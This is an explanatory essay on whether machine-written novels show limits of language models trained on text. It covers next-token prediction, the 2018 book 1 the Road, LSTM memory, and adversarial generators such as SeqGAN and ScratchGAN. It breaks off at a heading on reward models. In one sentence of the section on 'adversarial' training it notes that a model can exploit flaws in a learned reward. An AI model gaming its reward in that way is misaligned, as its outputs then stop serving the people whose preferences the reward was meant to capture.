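# Machine-written novels and the limits of models trained on text

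## The argument from machine-written novels, and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. It can write by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to the text. Since the late 2010s, artists, programmers and researchers have used language models to write whole novels. An early example is *1 the Road* (2018), which a neural network produced letter by letter. The sentences in the early books were mostly grammatical, but very little connected one page to the next.

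Critics drew a conclusion from this that goes well beyond fiction. A program that has processed far more prose than any novelist could read, and still cannot hold a story together, seems to lack something that more prose will not give it. On this view, models that learn patterns from text will stop short of general intelligence, which means, roughly, the ability to learn and perform a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. The science writer Thomas Hornigold gave an early version of the thought in 2018, when he wrote that "more layers!" or more data did not feel like enough. (Layers are the successive stages of computation in a neural network, and adding them makes the network larger.)

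Hornigold was reporting a hunch. As an argument, it needs five premises:

1. Language models learn the regularities of a corpus, the collection of text that their developers train them on.
2. The novels they write are grammatical but incoherent.
3. The incoherence comes from a lack of understanding or planning.
4. More data and larger models of the same kind will not supply understanding or planning.
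5. General intelligence requires them.

If all five premises hold, language models will not reach general intelligence by getting larger. But the premises need different kinds of support. Premise 2 is an observation about particular books and can go out of date. Premise 3 is a diagnosis, which the novels alone cannot establish, since incoherence may have more ordinary causes, such as a short memory. Premise 4 is a forecast, and premise 5 depends partly on what "general intelligence" means. The phrase "understanding or planning" is also loose, because a writer can understand every scene in a book and have no plan for the whole.

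Both of the usual replies dispute premise 4. One is that scale alone falsifies it, because larger models trained in the same way on more text write coherently where smaller ones did not. Wolfram (2023) gives a small example in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*. He had the simplest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continue a prompt at some length, and he called the result "at best a bit weird". The biggest GPT-3 model did better with the same prompt. A few passages picked by one author are weak evidence, but the comparison is a suitable way to test the effect of scale, because the two models share most of their design and differ greatly in size.

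The other reply is that changes in design do what size could not. Developers can train a model further on instructions and checked answers, increase the amount of text it takes into account at once, or add a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model an outline, notes, tools or repeated calls. Whether success by these means refutes premise 4 depends on what "of the same kind" covers. If it covers only networks trained solely on next-token prediction, a model with extra training and a notebook is of a different kind. Premise 4 then survives, but the conclusion applies only to systems that few people now use. The phrase could instead cover anything that writes one token after another. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) take this broad view in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook still in draft, when they describe a chat assistant's answers as "all just predicting tokens". This broader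 reading, which is the one worth testing, makes premise 4 a much bolder claim, and every coherent novel from a model with a scaffold counts against it.

### Tokens, a corpus and next-token prediction

A token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, can be a letter, a word or part of a word. In current English-language models most tokens are whole words. Other languages need more tokens per word, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words. The corpus is usually very large. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), learned from over 15 trillion tokens. Open models learn mainly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's snapshots of the web, to which developers add more carefully chosen material such as books and Wikipedia.

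Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to each token that could come next in a text. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the corpus, then adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, which is about 0.8 (−ln 0.44) if the next word was "all" and about 2.5 (−ln 0.08) if it was "that". To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. In the example, once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

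A language model cannot be a table of stock phrases, though premise 1 can make it sound like one. Wolfram points out that 40,000 common English words make 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion possible triples, while a crawl of the web holds perhaps a few hundred billion words. There are more possible 20-word sequences than particles in the universe. A model therefore has to estimate probabilities for sequences that nobody has ever written, and good estimates draw on more than grammar. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", a model can better predict the next word if it has learned that all three are flowers. So premise 1 is true on almost any reading, but it settles little, because the regularities of a corpus include facts about the world. It is harder to say whether they include enough about how plots work.

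Two features of the procedure offer alternatives to the explanation in premise 3. The first is how the program picks tokens. When Wolfram made GPT-2 choose the most probable word every time, the text soon became confused and repetitive. When he let it sometimes choose a less probable word, the text improved, though the model's understanding had not changed. The second is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. If the window holds only a few pages, the first chapter cannot influence the last, however well the model understands what it reads. Many novels are short enough to fit in current windows, which hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

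The scale reply leans on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how prediction error falls as model size, data or computation grows. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues on how best to spend a fixed amount of computation C. The best number of parameters N and the best number of training tokens D both grow roughly as its square root:

N ∝ C^(1/2), D ∝ C^(1/2)

A hundred times the computation thus calls for a model about ten times larger and about ten times as much text. Such laws forecast how well a model predicts tokens, averaged over a great many of them. Probably only a small share of the tokens in a novel depend on something that happened 200 pages earlier, so a model's average could improve steadily while it still loses track of its characters. The formula therefore doesn't establish that scale will repair fiction, and the only way to test that claim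 is to examine the stories that models write.

### Post-training and the word "adversarial"

Prediction on a large corpus, or pretraining, yields a model that continues text, which is less useful than it sounds. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with another request of the same sort, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training is the later training that turns such a text predictor into an assistant or problem solver. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages:

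- In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to a large number of instructions.
- In preference alignment, people or other models rank pairs of responses, and training raises the probability of the response they chose and lowers that of the one they rejected.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, mathematics above all, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

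The last of these fits fiction badly. A program can check that a story has 3,000 words and mentions a lighthouse, but it has no correct answer to compare against when checking whether the ending follows from the beginning.

People also describe text generators as "adversarially trained", a phrase with three meanings. One is a contest between two networks, in which a discriminator learns to tell the generator's text from real writing and the generator learns to fool the discriminator. This does not describe the leading text models. None of the four stages in Jurafsky and Martin's account (pretraining and the three above) has a discriminator, and pretraining doesn't need one because the corpus supplies the correct token at every position. They caution that the details of closed commercial models are unknown, so this applies only to the standard recipe.

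Elsewhere, "adversarial training" means training on inputs designed to cause errors, such as an image with a few altered pixels or a prompt that gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Developers of chat models do something similar when they train on examples of refusing harmful requests, but this is a safety measure and has little to do with how a model comes to write a chapter.

The loosest use of the term covers optimisation against a learned reward. In preference alignment, a reward function based on people's rankings scores the model's responses, and training pushes the model towards responses that score well. The model can end up exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is where the idea of an adversary comes from. This meaning does fit leading text models. The reward function still differs from a discriminator, because it separates responses people preferred from those they rejected,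 and a machine may have written both.

### Three definitions of general intelligence

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] has arrived" in response to OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considered, only the one based on task performance could certify the claim. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution.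 Premise 5, like Huang's announcement, lacks a definition, and three possible definitions give it different meanings.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given a system's built-in knowledge, how much experience it gets and how far the new tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays it well, we can infer a general ability to learn, but we can't infer this about a machine that acquired the skill another way.

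By Chollet's standard, a good machine-written novel would also be weak evidence of intelligence. A bad one might be more informative, because a system that produces a muddled plot after training on trillions of tokens has made poor use of its experience, at least for this task. Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one, and others have doubted that it covers all of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

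*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each counting for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The project page still listed those figures in August 2026, though both models were old by then.

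Writing makes up 3 of the 100 points, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got all 3. The sample item is a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise. A system could therefore get full marks for writing without being able to sustain a chapter, and failing to write a novel would not directly lower its score. The scores for reasoning and memory matter more to the argument. On-the-spot reasoning, which includes a planning task about a 14-day trip to three cities, rose from 0 out of 10 for GPT-4 to 7 for GPT-5, which got full marks for planning. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage. One sample item for it is a request to summarise the ending of a novel draft from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows as a workaround for this missing memory that fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. On their scoring, premise 4 looks wrong about planning, at least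 at the length of a travel itinerary, but has some support on memory. Neither result isolates the effect of scale, since GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in more than size.

The economic definition comes from OpenAI, whose charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the charter the year it came out. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI published in 2026 put less weight on AGI. Novels are a small part of the economy, so a system could write them badly and still meet this definition. An incoherent novel therefore matters only as evidence of a wider weakness. Premise 5 stands if the same weakness also ruins a long legal case or a year-long engineering project, but not if it is peculiar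 to fiction.

### Four levels of success in fiction

"Incoherent" in premise 2 also covers several different failings. It helps to separate four things that a story can get right:

- Fluency is grammatical, natural wording within and between neighbouring sentences.
- Consistency is the absence of contradictions with what the story has already established.
- Narrative structure is the arrangement of a whole book: causes, turning points, promises kept, an ending that follows.
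- Literary quality is what makes a book worth reading for its own sake, such as its voice or its insight into people, and readers disagree about it more than about the rest.

A text can have one of these without the next. A sea story is fluent but inconsistent if every sentence reads well but the carpenter loses his left hand in chapter 2 and ties a knot with both hands in chapter 9. Correcting that error would make the story consistent, but it may still lack structure, with one day at sea following another and nothing leading to anything. A mutiny, a betrayal that the opening prepared and a trial that settles it would give the story structure, but it may still be a routine adventure that no one would read twice.

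The levels are not strictly ordered, either. In the first edition of *Don Quixote*, Sancho Panza's donkey vanishes and later turns up under him again with no explanation, but nobody takes this as proof that Cervantes did not understand his own story. Contradictions are the easiest failing to count, but also the one best explained by forgetfulness. Premise 3 is more plausible for structure, because an ending that follows from 300 pages of events is hard to produce without something that works like a plan. It is less plausible for style, because many people who understand and plan well write dull prose.

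## 1 the Road (2018), a novel generated letter by letter

On 25 March 2017 the artist and programmer Ross Goodwin left Brooklyn for New Orleans in a black Cadillac fitted with sensors, a laptop and a receipt printer. Throughout the four-day drive, the laptop generated text and the printer printed it. Jean Boîte Éditions, a French publisher, published the result in 2018 as *1 the Road* and marketed it as the first novel written by a machine. Goodwin disagreed and suggested a book from the 1980s instead. Hornigold's doubt that more layers or more data would be enough comes from an article about *1 the Road*, so the book is one of the earliest pieces of evidence in the argument, but it is weak evidence, mostly because of how the system worked.

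### From the sensors to the page

The system took input from a surveillance camera on the trunk, a GPS unit on the roof, a microphone hanging from the ceiling and the computer's clock. The program turned each reading into a short piece of text, or seed, and a neural network continued the seed one letter at a time.

The camera's input went through the most steps. McDowell (2017), who worked for the Google group that supported the project and went along on the trip, describes them in *AI Poetry Hits the Road*. The camera took a picture every 20 seconds, an image-recognition network described the picture in a sentence, and the writing network added characters that were likely to follow that sentence. Merchant (2018), a journalist who interviewed Goodwin, reports that the GPS coordinates went onto the paper unchanged, followed by the network's continuation. The system also drew on data from Foursquare,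 a service that lists restaurants, shops and landmarks, so a nearby diner could start a sentence. It also used scraps of conversation from the microphone and the time from the clock.

Goodwin assembled three corpora for the writing network from nearly 200 books. One was mostly poetry, one was science fiction, and one was what he called "bleak" literature. Each had about 20 million words (120 megabytes). He left out Kerouac and other American road writing because using it felt like cheating. According to Merchant, each sentence came from a network trained on only one of the three corpora, and Goodwin could switch between them as he liked.

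Plenty of novelists have read as much prose as this network learned from. At 250 words a minute, a person could read all 60 million words in 4,000 hours, or about eleven years at an hour a day. Llama 3.1 405B learned from roughly 200,000 times as much text.

Goodwin picked the books, the route and the sensors, and he left the network's wording almost untouched, typing errors included. Heflin (2020), in *AI-generated literature and the vectorized Word*, a thesis on three printed machine-written books, follows the human work through four stages: turning material into data, turning the data into numbers, generating the text and laying out the pages. McDowell puts the output of the drive at 200,000 words, while *Spec Acts*, an essay on the book from the University of Maryland, puts the published text at 20,000. If both figures are right, nine tenths of the output never reached print.

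### What holds together in a sentence

The book opens with the sentence "It was nine seventeen in the morning, and the house was heavy." The spelling is right, which is an achievement for a program that builds every word from letters. Both clauses are in the past tense, the comma and the "and" join them correctly, and "in the morning" suits the hour. The time was accurate because the clock supplied it. According to Goodwin, the network generated everything after "nine seventeen". The second clause has no connection to the drive, and the seed contained no house. A house in a novel can be heavy with grief or with heat, and a reader will readily imagine something of the kind, but nothing in the system supplied such a meaning.

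Other sentences are harder to make sense of. The website Futurism picked out a passage that includes "A military apple breaks in", which is grammatical but describes nothing. Of the four levels of success in fiction, the book achieves fluency for much of its length. Its consistency is hardly tested, because it establishes so little that a later sentence could contradict. It has almost no narrative structure. Merchant read it more or less in one sitting and found some striking lines, but he was not sure it had a cohesive arc.

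One recurring character is a painter, who first appears in the third line, asking "What is it?", and keeps returning to say other things. Goodwin found this strange. The most likely explanation is that training on those books made "the painter" a probable phrase, so the network generated it repeatedly in separate sentences. The painter could not develop from one appearance to the next because each sentence, Goodwin told Merchant, was "an independent generative process". The trip connects the sentences, as the clock advances, the coordinates move south and west, and the diners and bridges appear in the order the car passed them.

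### How an LSTM carries text forward

The network that wrote the text was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size list of numbers, called the state, from each token to the next. Earlier text can affect the next prediction only through this state. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 because simpler recurrent networks had great trouble learning to retain information for more than a few steps.

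An LSTM's state has two parts, a cell c that serves as the longer-lasting store and a working state h that the network uses for its predictions. At each letter, the network goes through these steps:

1. It takes in the new letter and the working state left by the letter before.
2. From these it computes three gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and a list of candidate values g that it could store.
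3. It multiplies the old contents of the cell by the forget gate f, then adds the candidates multiplied by the input gate i.
4. It squeezes the new contents into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies them by the output gate o, which gives the new working state.
5. It turns the working state into a probability for every possible next letter. The program draws one letter, prints it and feeds it back in at step 1.

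Steps 3 and 4, with every multiplication done entry by entry, are:

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

h(new) = o × tanh(c(new))

Suppose one entry in the cell records whether a quotation is open. At an opening quotation mark, the input gate lets a 1 into that entry. The forget gate stays close to 1 while the character is speaking, which preserves the entry, and drops to 0 at the closing mark, which erases it. No programmer writes this rule, so the network has to learn it during training, which adjusts the parameters that compute the gates.

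The network can hold a value for a long time only if its forget gate stays very close to 1. A forget gate of 0.99 keeps 37% of a value after 100 letters and less than 0.01% after 1,000. To keep half of a value over the 600,000 characters of a 100,000-word novel, the gate would have to average about 0.999999. The design allows this, but it is unclear whether training would ever push the network towards it.

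In practice it hardly could, because of how programmers train recurrent networks. To correct an error, the training program retraces the calculation backwards, letter by letter, to work out how each parameter contributed to it. Retracing a whole book would mean storing hundreds of thousands of steps, so programmers cut the process off after a short stretch. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) treats this truncation as a necessity when the text is long. The example code in *implement char rnn in pytorch* (2020), a programmer's notes on building a letter-level LSTM, uses between 10 and 40 letters at a time, and Microsoft's *A Whirlwind Tour of Recurrent Neural Networks (no shortcuts)* suggests 50 steps for small collections of text. Goodwin's corpora average six characters per word, counting spaces, so 50 letters is about eight words.

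Suppose a storm breaks in a story, and 300 letters later the network predicts that the deck is dry. The actual word is "wet", so the program corrects the network. But it retraces only the last 50 letters, so it can adjust how the network used its state but not the earlier failure to store the storm. The network may still retain some information for longer than one 50-letter stretch, because programmers can pass the state from one stretch to the next, and a method that works over 40 letters, such as keeping track of an open quotation, may also work over 400. If Goodwin's settings were similar, though, his network was directly corrected on phrases and short sentences but not on scenes.

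### Why spelling comes before plot

Longer stretches would help less than one might hope, because next-letter training itself favours local patterns. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, a 1951 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon, provides the relevant figures. Shannon measured uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A model's training penalty is the same kind of quantity if it is calculated with base-2 logarithms. Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and his last figure comes from an experiment in which people guessed the next letter of a passage.

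| What the predictor knows | Uncertainty per letter, in bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so all 27 symbols are equally likely | 4.75 |
| How common each letter is | 4.03 |
| The previous letter as well | 3.32 |
| The previous two letters | 3.1 |
| About 100 preceding letters (people guessing) | 0.6 to 1.3 |

Knowing letter frequencies and the two previous letters removes about a third of the uncertainty about the next letter. Knowing the previous hundred letters, or about 17 words, reduces it to about one bit. Everything earlier in a novel, including who the characters are and what they want, can only reduce that last bit, and a good part of it would probably remain with any amount of context.

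Retaining one plot fact barely improves a model's predictions over a whole novel. Suppose that in chapter 1 of a 100,000-word novel, a widow hides a key in a clock. In chapter 20 her son goes to fetch it, and the text reads "he took the key from the clock". A model that has lost the information from chapter 1 has to spread its probability over drawers, shelves, pockets and boxes. If it gives "clock" a probability of 1/32, the word takes 5 bits to encode, nearly all of them for the first two letters, since little else fits after "cl". A model that has kept the information needs almost no bits for the word. At about one bit per letter, the whole novel takes around 600,000 bits, so the 5 bits saved are less than a thousandth of 1% of the total.

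About one in a thousand letters in English is a q, so q occurs around 500 times in the novel. Predicting the u that follows from letter frequencies alone adds about 5 bits to the model's penalty each time. Learning that u follows q therefore reduces the total penalty by some 2,500 bits, 500 times as much as knowing where the key is, and requires a memory of one letter instead of half a million. Training changes the parameters most where the change reduces the total penalty most, so the model learns spelling first, then common words and grammar, and plot much later. Readers have the opposite priorities, and will forgive a misspelling but notice if the son finds the key in a drawer.

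Remembering a fact like the hidden key still earns the model a small reward, however. A novel contains thousands of such facts, and a model that has already mastered spelling and grammar has few other ways to improve. The arithmetic implies that models will learn plot late and need a great deal of text and computation to do so, but it doesn't rule out their learning it.

### Dependence over distance

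The physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark asked how quickly one part of a text stops being informative about another, in *Critical Behavior in Physics and Probabilistic Formal Languages* (2017). Their measure was mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one letter reveals, on average, about another letter d places away. They proved that in a simple Markov model, where the next symbol depends only on the present one, mutual information I falls exponentially:

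I(d) ∝ e^(−d/k), for some constant k

In a 100-megabyte sample of English Wikipedia they found a much slower decline, close to a power law:

I(d) ∝ d^(−a), for some constant a

The difference is very large over a few pages. If the Markov model's mutual information halves every 10 letters, it halves 99 times between distances of 10 and 1,000 letters and is effectively zero. Under a power law with a = 1, a hundredth of it remains. Lin and Tegmark's explanation is that language is nested, with letters inside words, words inside sentences and sentences inside larger units, so two letters far apart on the page may both depend on the same topic or chapter. Lin and Tegmark showed that grammars with this nested form can produce power laws.

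So a model that uses only nearby letters must miss something that real text contains. An LSTM is not limited in this way. Lin and Tegmark trained a letter-level LSTM on the Wikipedia sample, and in the text it generated, the dependence between letters at different distances was much closer to that of real articles than a Markov model's was. This makes it harder to blame everything in *1 the Road* on the type of network. The measure is coarse, though. An article about whales keeps using the word "whale", which is enough to link letters a thousand places apart, and a program could match that without being able to tell a story.

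### Earlier books by programs

Programs were writing incoherent books well before neural networks were. Goodwin's candidate for the first machine-written novel was *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984), by a program called Racter. William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter, who wrote Racter, gave it sentence patterns and lists of words to fill them with, so its grammar was sound. It could also carry a name or a theme from one sentence to the next.

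National Novel Generation Month, which began in 2013, invites programmers each November to write code that generates a 50,000-word novel. Smithsonian Magazine's *Computers Write Novels Faster Than You Do* reports the technology site The Verge's view that the results tend to be "choppy, flat, or incoherent". One of the better-known entries, *World Clock* by Nick Montfort of MIT, describes a small incident somewhere in the world for every minute of a day. The clock gives the book its order, much as the road does in *1 the Road*, and Montfort needed only a short program with no neural network.

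Incoherence, then, is not unique to systems that learned from text. Goodwin's network was new in how it became fluent. It learned words and the past tense from examples, starting from single letters, without being given a word list or a rule for the past tense. The regularities of a corpus in premise 1 of the argument must therefore include both.

### Which faults come from learning on text

The lack of continuity between sentences is the book's most obvious fault, and it comes from the set-up. A human novelist would do no better if handed slips of paper with a time or a caption at the top, and told to finish each in one sentence without seeing the earlier slips. The Surrealists got similar results on purpose with a similar game, exquisite corpse. The strings of coordinates were also Goodwin's decision. The mangled dialogue is probably due in part to the microphone, which supplied casual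 speech as seed text to a network trained on books.

The cause of faults inside a sentence is harder to identify. "A military apple" might show that the network had no idea what an apple is, but it might equally be an accident of drawing letters at random. A program that has printed "military a" could still produce "attack" or "army", but if it happens to draw a "p" and then another, it must finish a word such as "apple" regardless of the words before it. Training on a corpus of only 20 million words, possibly the poetry one, would have made such errors more likely. One book is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations, and so cannot establish premise 3, which attributes incoherence to a lack of understanding or planning. A larger network trained on more text could provide that evidence. GPT-2 and GPT-3 provided this test using the transformer, a design that can access earlier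 text directly instead of compressing it all into a running state.

Any model that learns from finished text by predicting the next token would still face two difficulties. Training rewards it very little for remembering a distant fact, whether or not it is an LSTM. A corpus of novels also seldom includes outlines and abandoned drafts, so the model has to infer how an author planned a book from the book alone. Both are reasons to expect trouble with narrative structure, though a model might still learn it eventually. *1 the Road* cannot help settle the question, because Goodwin's program would have lost track of the plot at every full stop even if his network had been good at plots.

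## Text generators trained against a discriminator

Next-token training gives almost no weight to a distant plot fact, such as a key being in a clock, because getting it wrong barely changes the average penalty. A network that processed the whole story and classified it as human or machine-written could give that fact more weight, because a son finding the key in the wrong place might reveal that a machine wrote the story. Adversarial training provides such a network. From 2016, researchers used it to build a series of text generators, which wrote little more than single sentences and mostly did worse than ordinary models. Since 2025, researchers have returned to the method to adjust large models that can already write.

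### The contest between generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. They compete over one quantity:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

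E means an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The first term is high when D gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated images a probability near 0. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. G can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing images that D rates as likely to be real. If D gives a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the sum for that pair is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. If D cannot distinguish them and gives both 0.5, the sum falls to −ln 4, or about −1.39.

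Goodfellow and colleagues proved that −ln 4 is the lowest value the generator G can reach against the best possible discriminator, and that G reaches it only when its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the training data. Next-token training has the same ideal result, a model whose probabilities match those of the corpus. In theory, then, both methods have the same upper limit.

The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum in every round. In practice, programmers alternate small updates to the two networks. If G trains for too long while D stays the same, G minimizes its loss by repeatedly producing whatever D scores highest. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario". It is now usually called mode collapse, meaning that a generator produces a narrow range of outputs despite widely varied training data. On a corpus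 of sea stories and ghost stories, a generator that writes only convincing ghost stories can fool the discriminator for a while. Next-token training would immediately give that generator a high loss, because the loss on a real sea story, −ln p, grows without limit as the probability p that the generator assigns to the story approaches zero.

### Why choosing a word blocks the gradient

With images, the discriminator can guide the generator in small steps. The training program calculates how each pixel should change to raise the discriminator's score, and passes this information, called the gradient, back through the pixels to the generator's parameters. Words don't allow such small steps, because a pixel can become 1% brighter but no word lies 1% of the way from "dry" to "wet". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that such guidance therefore makes little sense for text.

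The gradient stops where the program draws a token. If a small adjustment raises the probability of "wet" from 0.30 to 0.31, the program will nearly always draw the same word, and the discriminator, which receives only that word, will give the same score. Next-token training avoids the problem because it calculates its penalty from the probabilities themselves, without a draw.

SeqGAN gets around the obstacle with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the finished result. The generator, an LSTM, first learns by ordinary next-token prediction. It then writes complete sequences, and the discriminator's estimate that a sequence is real becomes its reward. To find out which tokens deserve the credit, the program stops after each one, has the generator finish the sequence N times at random, and averages the scores:

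value of a token = (1/N) × [D(completion 1) + … + D(completion N)]

Training then raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its value. If completions of "The storm soaked the deck" score 0.6 on average and completions of "The storm soaked the idea" score 0.1, the update for "deck" is weighted six times as heavily. The discriminator then retrains on the new output, and the cycle repeats. Yu and colleagues found that the two models had to be kept in balance here too. When they updated the generator many times for each update of the discriminator, the scores gradually became misleading.

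The random completions are practical only for short texts. One completion after every token of a 20-token sequence takes 190 extra tokens. Scoring a single draft of a 100,000-word novel this way would take about 5 billion, counting one token per word.

Yu and colleagues kept to short texts. They trained one SeqGAN generator on 16,394 classical Chinese quatrains of 20 characters each and asked 70 experts to say which of 60 poems were by people. The experts judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written, against 42% of those by the same kind of network with ordinary next-token training and 60% of the real ones. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey, called SeqGAN's results promising. Two of the better-known successors changed what the generator learns from the discriminator. LeakGAN passes some of the discriminator's internal information to the generator, which would otherwise get only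 a score. MaskGAN, which learns by filling in blanks, gives a reward for each token instead of only at the end of the sequence. Both still needed next-token training first.

### Comparing models at many temperatures

Later in 2018, *Language GANs Falling Short*, by Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, argued that most of this progress came from a flaw in how it was measured. (GAN is short for generative adversarial network.) Researchers had mainly measured the quality of individual sentences. A model can raise its quality score by writing fewer kinds of sentence, and one that only repeated a single good sentence would get a perfect score.

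Any language model can trade variety for quality without further training, through a setting called temperature. If s is the score a network gives a token and α is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is proportional to e^(s/α). At α = 1, the model's learned probabilities are unchanged. At α = 0.5, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for three candidate words become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Lower temperatures therefore give safer and less varied text. Caccia and colleagues' ordinary model, trained on news, produced ungrammatical text at a temperature of 2. At 1 its sentences were grammatical but often incoherent, at 0.7 they were good and still varied, and at 0 it produced the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

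Temperature changes the ranking on SeqGAN's main laboratory test. Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised LSTM as the source of "real" text, so that they could calculate exactly how probable any generated sequence was. Lower scores are better on this test. SeqGAN scored 8.74, LeakGAN 7.04 and the best adversarial system in the comparison 6.91. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, worse than all three, but at 0.4 it scored 5.50 and beat them. At 0.001 it scored 4.58 by writing almost the same sequence every time.

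To compare models more fairly, Caccia and colleagues proposed running each one at a range of temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. This gives a curve for each model, where earlier work had a single point. One model is better than another if it has higher quality at every level of diversity. Their results on news sentences show why single points are misleading. In the table, BLEU-5 measures how much the generated sentences overlap with real news in runs of up to five words. Self-BLEU-5 measures the same overlap among the generated sentences, so a high value means repetition.

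| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 (quality, higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (repetition, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The ordinary model beats LeakGAN on both measures. TextGAN, another adversarial system, has collapsed almost completely. SeqGAN is less repetitive than the ordinary model but much worse in quality, so we can't tell which is better from their two points alone. The full curves show that the ordinary model did better than the adversarial ones across the whole range.

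Caccia and colleagues gave the adversarial models an advantage in the comparison. They built their own generator with improvements from several earlier papers and tried 300 combinations of settings for each dataset. The ordinary model ran on the same code with adversarial training switched off, and got a sixth as many trials. The best adversarial versions were those that adversarial training had changed least, with a long period of ordinary training and the smallest adversarial updates. The variety of the generator's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

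Adversarial training was supposed to fix exposure bias. An ordinary model sees only correct text during training but has to continue its own text when it generates, so one odd word can lead to another. This would be a natural explanation for novels that lose coherence. Caccia and colleagues judged exposure bias a smaller problem than the difficulties of adversarial training. That conclusion needs caution, because their "long-text" dataset consisted of single sentences of at most 50 tokens, which are too short to show errors that build up over a chapter.

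### ScratchGAN's reply

The strongest defence of adversarial text generation came from DeepMind's *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), which used no ordinary pre-training. The team reasoned that if the best adversarial models were those that had changed least during adversarial training, pre-training might be confining them to solutions close to the one ordinary training produces.

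The ScratchGAN system has a recurrent discriminator that scores the sentence after every word, so the generator gets useful feedback even when a sentence goes wrong early. The reward at each word is 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the word is real. It runs from −1 for an obvious fake to 1 for a convincing continuation. ScratchGAN also uses very large batches of generated sentences to average out the noise in the rewards, and several techniques to keep the discriminator from memorising the training data. None of 50 runs from different random starting points collapsed, which is good evidence that mode collapse is not an inevitable result of adversarial training.

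ScratchGAN had a perplexity of 154 on news sentences, against 42 for an LSTM with ordinary training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Ordinary training has an advantage here because it minimises perplexity directly, but the gap is large, at nearly two extra bits per word. On another measure, which compares the overall meaning of generated and real sentences, ScratchGAN did slightly better than the LSTM. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues concluded that ScratchGAN gave up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

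"Global" here refers to a single sentence. ScratchGAN learned from individual sentences of up to 50 words in the news collection and up to 100 in a larger collection from Wikipedia. A hundred words is a thousandth of a 100,000-word novel, and SeqGAN's 20-token sequences are a five-thousandth. Even within a sentence, the measures were poor tests of whether the text made sense. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues scored a simple program that picks each word based on the previous four, and it came within 0.3% of real text on BLEU-5 although its sentences were very poor. Researchers in this area were still trying to reach the first of the four levels of success in fiction.

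### Reward models, and the discriminator's return

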